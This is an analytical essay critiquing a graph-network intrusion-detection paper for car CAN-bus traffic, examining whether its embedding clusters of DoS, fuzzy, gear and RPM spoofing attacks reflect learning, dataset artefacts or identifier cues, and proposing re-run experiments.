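Frenken and colleagues turn each window of 100 messages into a graph. Every identifier is a node, and links join identifiers whose messages directly follow each other. Each node has three numbers: the identifier itself, its share of the 100 messages and its average payload.

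Bursts of forged gear messages and forged RPM messages change different nodes, and each node carries the identifier that distinguishes the two. The training label is only "attack" or "normal", so it does not include this difference.

### The Car-Hacking recordings

The plots use the Car-Hacking dataset, which the Hacking and Countermeasures Research Lab (HCRL) recorded through the diagnostic socket of a Hyundai YF Sonata. The dataset has one file of normal traffic and one for each attack type. According to HCRL, each attack file covers 30 to 40 minutes and contains 300 bursts of injected messages, each lasting three to five seconds.

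The DoS messages all have the identifier 0000, which has the highest priority, and the fuzzy messages have random identifiers. The forged gear and RPM messages use the genuine identifiers, which *A Robust Multi-Stage Intrusion Detection System for In-Vehicle Network Security* (2024) gives as 1087 and 790.

Verma, Iannacone and colleagues (2020) examined the public datasets of attacks on car networks in *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research*. They thought Car-Hacking was probably the most widely used, and papers such as *CANMentor* (2026) still use it. But they did not consider it good even for testing a simple detector. They decoded the signals and confirmed that someone was driving the car in the normal file but not during the attacks. The injected messages also disrupt the timing of the traffic so much that they are easy to detect.

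Each attack file also has a long gap near the end, lasting 22 seconds in the DoS file and around 3,000 seconds in the others. The gaps probably matter little here, because the network does not receive message times. A bigger problem is that each attack type has its own file, so colouring the attack windows by type is the same as colouring them by recording. The plots therefore cannot show whether the windows cluster by attack type or by recording.

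### Three rules for naming the attack

The identifiers alone should be enough to name the attack in almost every attack window. A classifier could apply these rules in order:

1. If the window contains an identifier that normal traffic never uses, other than 0000, the attack is fuzzy.
2. If it contains 0000, the attack is DoS.
3. In any other window, compare the numbers of gear and RPM messages with their usual numbers. The attack is on whichever has risen more.

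The fuzzy rule works because an 11-bit identifier has 2,048 possible values and normal traffic uses few of them. *Adaptive Fusion of Graph-Based Ensembles for Automotive Intrusion Detection*, a later draft from the same group, says a typical graph has 20 to 50 nodes. Even if normal traffic used 50 identifiers, about 97.5% of random ones would trigger the rule. If a window contained two random messages, the chance that neither would trigger it is about 0.06%.

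The DoS rule works because ordinary control units do not usually send 0000. The last rule relies on control units sending most messages at a fixed rate, so that a rise in one identifier's frequency stands out. This rule could fail if a window contained only a few forged messages.

HCRL says it injected a message every 0.3 milliseconds in the DoS attack, every 0.5 milliseconds in the fuzzy attack and every millisecond in the spoofing attacks. These intervals do not fit the number of injected messages that *SecureBERT and LLAMA 2 Empowered Control Area Network Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) reports for each file. The table compares each reported count with the count these intervals would produce in 300 bursts of three to five seconds, the number and length HCRL describes. It also gives the average interval that would produce the reported count at the stated burst length, and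 the average burst length that would produce it at the stated interval.

| Attack | Injected messages | Number implied by HCRL | Interval that would fit | Burst length that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 587,521 | 3.0–5.0 million | 1.5–2.6 ms | 0.6 s |
| Fuzzy | 491,847 | 1.8–3.0 million | 1.8–3.0 ms | 0.8 s |
| Gear | 597,252 | 0.9–1.5 million | 1.5–2.5 ms | 2.0 s |
| RPM | 654,897 | 0.9–1.5 million | 1.4–2.3 ms | 2.2 s |

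The counts seem reliable. *AI-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems (IDS) on the ROAD Dataset* (2024) gives the same numbers of injected messages for DoS, gear and RPM attacks. The total in *An Anomaly Detection System Based on Generative Classifiers for Controller Area Network* (2024) differs from the sum of the four attack counts by only 20. So either the intervals were longer than HCRL states, or the bursts were shorter.

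The rules should work in both cases. The normal file contains 988,872 messages over about 500 seconds, or roughly 1,980 per second. If normal traffic continued at that rate during the attacks and the bursts lasted three to five seconds, a window inside a burst would contain about 14 to 27 injected messages on average. If the stated intervals are right instead, it would contain about 34 to 63. These numbers would be higher if the attack displaced any normal messages.

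The last rule could mislabel some windows that barely overlap a burst, because they might contain only one or two injected messages. If the injected messages were fairly evenly spaced, such windows would make up well under 1% of all attack windows. The rules should therefore name nearly every attack correctly, but confirming this would require running them on the logs.

No single identifier reveals all four attacks, so there is some reason to expect a two-label detector to treat them differently. But it could instead detect all four by the drop in ordinary traffic. If 20 of the 100 messages in a window are injected, only 80 are ordinary, and the shares of most ordinary identifiers fall by about a fifth.

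### Why the left-hand plot could still look mixed

If the input identifies the attacks so clearly, the loose groups in the left-hand plot need an explanation. UMAP requires the same number of values for every point, but the graphs have different numbers of nodes, so Frenken and colleagues must have summarised each graph or plotted something else. They mention "raw input statistics" but do not say which, and they give conflicting descriptions of the plot in the text and the caption.

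One simple way to summarise a window is to average each of the three node numbers over all its nodes, but this would discard most of what the rules use. The shares in a window always add up to 1, so with 25 identifiers the average share is 1/25, whichever identifier the attacker is forging. The average identifier would also stay the same if the same 25 appeared. Gear and RPM attacks would then differ only in their average payload, and UMAP might well mix them.

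Suppose there are only two identifiers, coded 1 and 2. Their shares are 0.8 and 0.2 in a gear attack, and 0.2 and 0.8 in an RPM attack. In both attacks the average code is 1.5 and the average share is 0.5, so averaging the raw features loses the difference between them. Even an untrained network can avoid this loss, because it transforms each node before averaging.

An untrained unit might add a node's code and share, subtract 2, and replace any negative result with 0. For the gear attack, the two nodes would then give 0 and 0.2, which average 0.1. For the RPM attack, they would give 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4. The unit separates the two attacks, which shows how a mixed "before" plot and a clear "after" plot could arise without learning. The real network also mixes information between linked nodes, which this example leaves out.

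If the left-hand plot shows individual messages instead, the attacks could look mixed only because a single message does not show how common its identifier has become. Either way, a fair comparison would use the full list of identifier shares and payloads for the same windows.

### A short path to the embedding

The network's design makes it easier for information from the input to reach the embedding. It is a graph attention network, in which each layer updates a node by taking a weighted average over linked nodes. The larger version has five such layers and the smaller one has two. In most networks the last layer would receive only the output of the layer before it. Frenken and colleagues instead join the outputs of all the graph layers into one long list,

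h = [h₁, h₂, …, h_L],

where L is the number of layers. The first part, h₁, has passed through only one round of mixing and a simple non-linear function. If all the layers have outputs of the same size, h₁ makes up a fifth of the list in the larger network and half of it in the smaller one.

Joining the layers also means that later layers cannot remove a separation that an earlier one has made. If D₁ is the distance between two windows in the first layer's output, D₂ the distance in the second layer's output, and so on, then their squared distance in the joined list is

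D² = D₁² + D₂² + … + D_L².

Suppose gear and RPM windows are 1 apart in the first layer's output and identical in all the others. They are still 1 apart in the joined list. The detector could separate attack from normal without using the first layer's numbers, and training would then not directly penalize the difference.

The plotted embeddings come from the penultimate layer, but the paper does not make clear whether that is the joined list or a later layer. *KD-GAT*, the previous paper by Frenken and colleagues, places three ordinary layers after the graph layers. If the newer network has them too, the joined list passes through two of them before reaching the plotted layer, and the formula no longer applies exactly. Even so, information from the input could reach the plot after passing through only one graph layer. Scoring each layer's output would show where the attack types first become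 separate.

### What the paper leaves out

Frenken and colleagues omit separation scores, an untrained baseline, UMAP's settings and the distance measure, and they do not say whether they rescaled the input. They also do not state the random seed or how many plots they made, so readers cannot tell whether another run would look the same.

The paper does not specify whether the plotted network is the larger "teacher" or the smaller "student" trained to imitate it. Its training description still contains the placeholder "Include batch size, learning rate, and epochs" and gives none of the three. *KD-GAT* gives these details, but for a different version of the network.

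It is also unclear how much the windows overlap. In *KD-GAT*, each window held 50 messages and started 50 messages after the previous one (a step of 50), so the windows did not overlap. The newer paper uses windows of 100 messages but does not give the step. If it stayed at 50, neighbouring windows would share half their messages. The overlap also affects the number of dots in the plots. Plotting a tenth of the windows would give roughly 17,000 dots without overlap, but about 1.7 million if each window started one message after the last.

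Finally, the plot may include windows that the network was trained on. Frenken and colleagues used 80% of their data for training and 20% for validation, and they mention a separate test set from the dataset's providers. HCRL's description of Car-Hacking lists the four attack files and the normal file but no test set. If the team sampled from the combined training and validation data, about four fifths of the plotted attack windows would be training examples.

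### What the plots do suggest

Despite these omissions, the right-hand plot suggests that someone could use the embeddings to recognise these four attacks on this car, if UMAP did not receive the attack types. The separation of gear from RPM attacks is the most informative part, because both attacks forge a reading and the network could easily have treated them alike.

The clusters may also be real, because the attacks start and stop abruptly. Most windows contain either no injected messages or many of one kind, which would naturally produce dense groups with few points between them. But the same groups should then appear in the identifier counts before any network processes them.

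### Later work by the same group

Frenken and colleagues submitted the paper on 6 August 2025 and do not appear to have revised it since. No one appears to have published an independent re-run of the plots.

The draft on adaptive fusion is the closest thing to a later version of the paper. Its network is substantially different. Each node has 35 features instead of three, including the time between messages, and an additional trained component combines the layers instead of simply joining them in a list. If the same clusters appeared in this network, that would be some evidence that they don't depend on one design. But the draft describes the clusters in almost the same words as the original paper, so it is hard to tell whether the team repeated the analysis or kept the old text. Parts of the draft are placeholders, and it reports no separation score or untrained baseline.

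The group has also released data for the draft, *GraphIDS Paper Data*. According to its description, one file gives the two UMAP coordinates of each window and labels it as attack or normal. That file omits the attack type, and the dataset does not include the full embeddings, so outsiders cannot use it to check the clusters. Another file contains sample graphs labelled by attack type, which could help test how well the input separates the types.

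### A re-run on the same data

Re-running the experiment on public data could settle most of these questions. Researchers could cut the recordings into non-overlapping windows, train on the first 200 bursts in each attack file, and score only attack windows from the last 100. They would measure a linear probe's balanced accuracy and the AMI of clusters found without labels.

A follow-up study would apply both measurements to the full list of identifier shares and payloads, the three averages over nodes, 100 untrained networks and several detectors trained with different seeds. It would also train some networks on shuffled attack and normal labels. It would score each network's layers both separately and together.

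Every attack file in the dataset contains normal traffic between the attack bursts, so the recordings can be compared using normal traffic alone. If normal windows from the four files form four groups in the embedding, differences between the recordings could produce clusters without any attack.

The published figures suggest such differences. The DoS and fuzzy files contain about 1,320 and 1,360 normal messages per second, while the gear and RPM files contain about 1,970 and 2,030. These rates are the number of normal messages divided by the length of recording that Verma and colleagues consider usable. The attacks may have caused the lower rates in the DoS and fuzzy files, since floods and random messages can displace normal ones. Comparing normal windows taken well away from the bursts would help to check this.

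Another check would be to replace the identifiers with random numbers before building each graph, using a new mapping for each window. The graphs would still show that one identifier had become common, but not which one. If gear and RPM attacks then mixed together, their original separation must have depended on the identifiers.

| Possible source of the clusters | What the re-run should find |
|---|---|
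| Identifiers in the input | The three rules and a probe on the full list name nearly every attack. Hiding the identifiers makes gear and RPM attacks much harder to separate. |
| A poor summary in the left-hand plot | Clusters from the full list match the attack types much better than clusters from the three averages. |
| The network's architecture | Untrained networks score about as well as trained ones, and the first layer alone already separates the types. |
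| Differences between recordings | Normal windows also group by file, even far from any attack. |
| Training on attack and normal labels | Trained networks clearly beat nearly all untrained networks and those trained on shuffled labels. |

More than one of these could be true. Most likely, the rules and the full list both identify almost every attack, so training could make the types only slightly more decodable. Training could still cluster each type more tightly, and a higher AMI than in the untrained networks would be evidence of this.

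A harder test would use ROAD, the dataset that Verma and colleagues released with their survey. It comes from one car and has 12 normal recordings totalling about three hours and 33 attack recordings totalling about 30 minutes. During every attack, the car ran on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn in place. Most attack types have three recordings, so researchers could test whether windows from different recordings group by attack type.

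In some of ROAD's files, Verma and colleagues deleted the genuine message before each forged one, so the number of messages with each identifier looks normal. Two of the attacks, one that sets the speedometer to its maximum and one that turns off the reverse-light signal, also forge messages with the same identifier. The three rules could not tell these attacks apart. A two-label detector might also fail, because the reverse-light attack changes a single bit and might barely affect the average payload. If the detector's embeddings separated the two attacks across recordings but those of untrained networks did not, that would be much better evidence of learning than the Car-Hacking plots.
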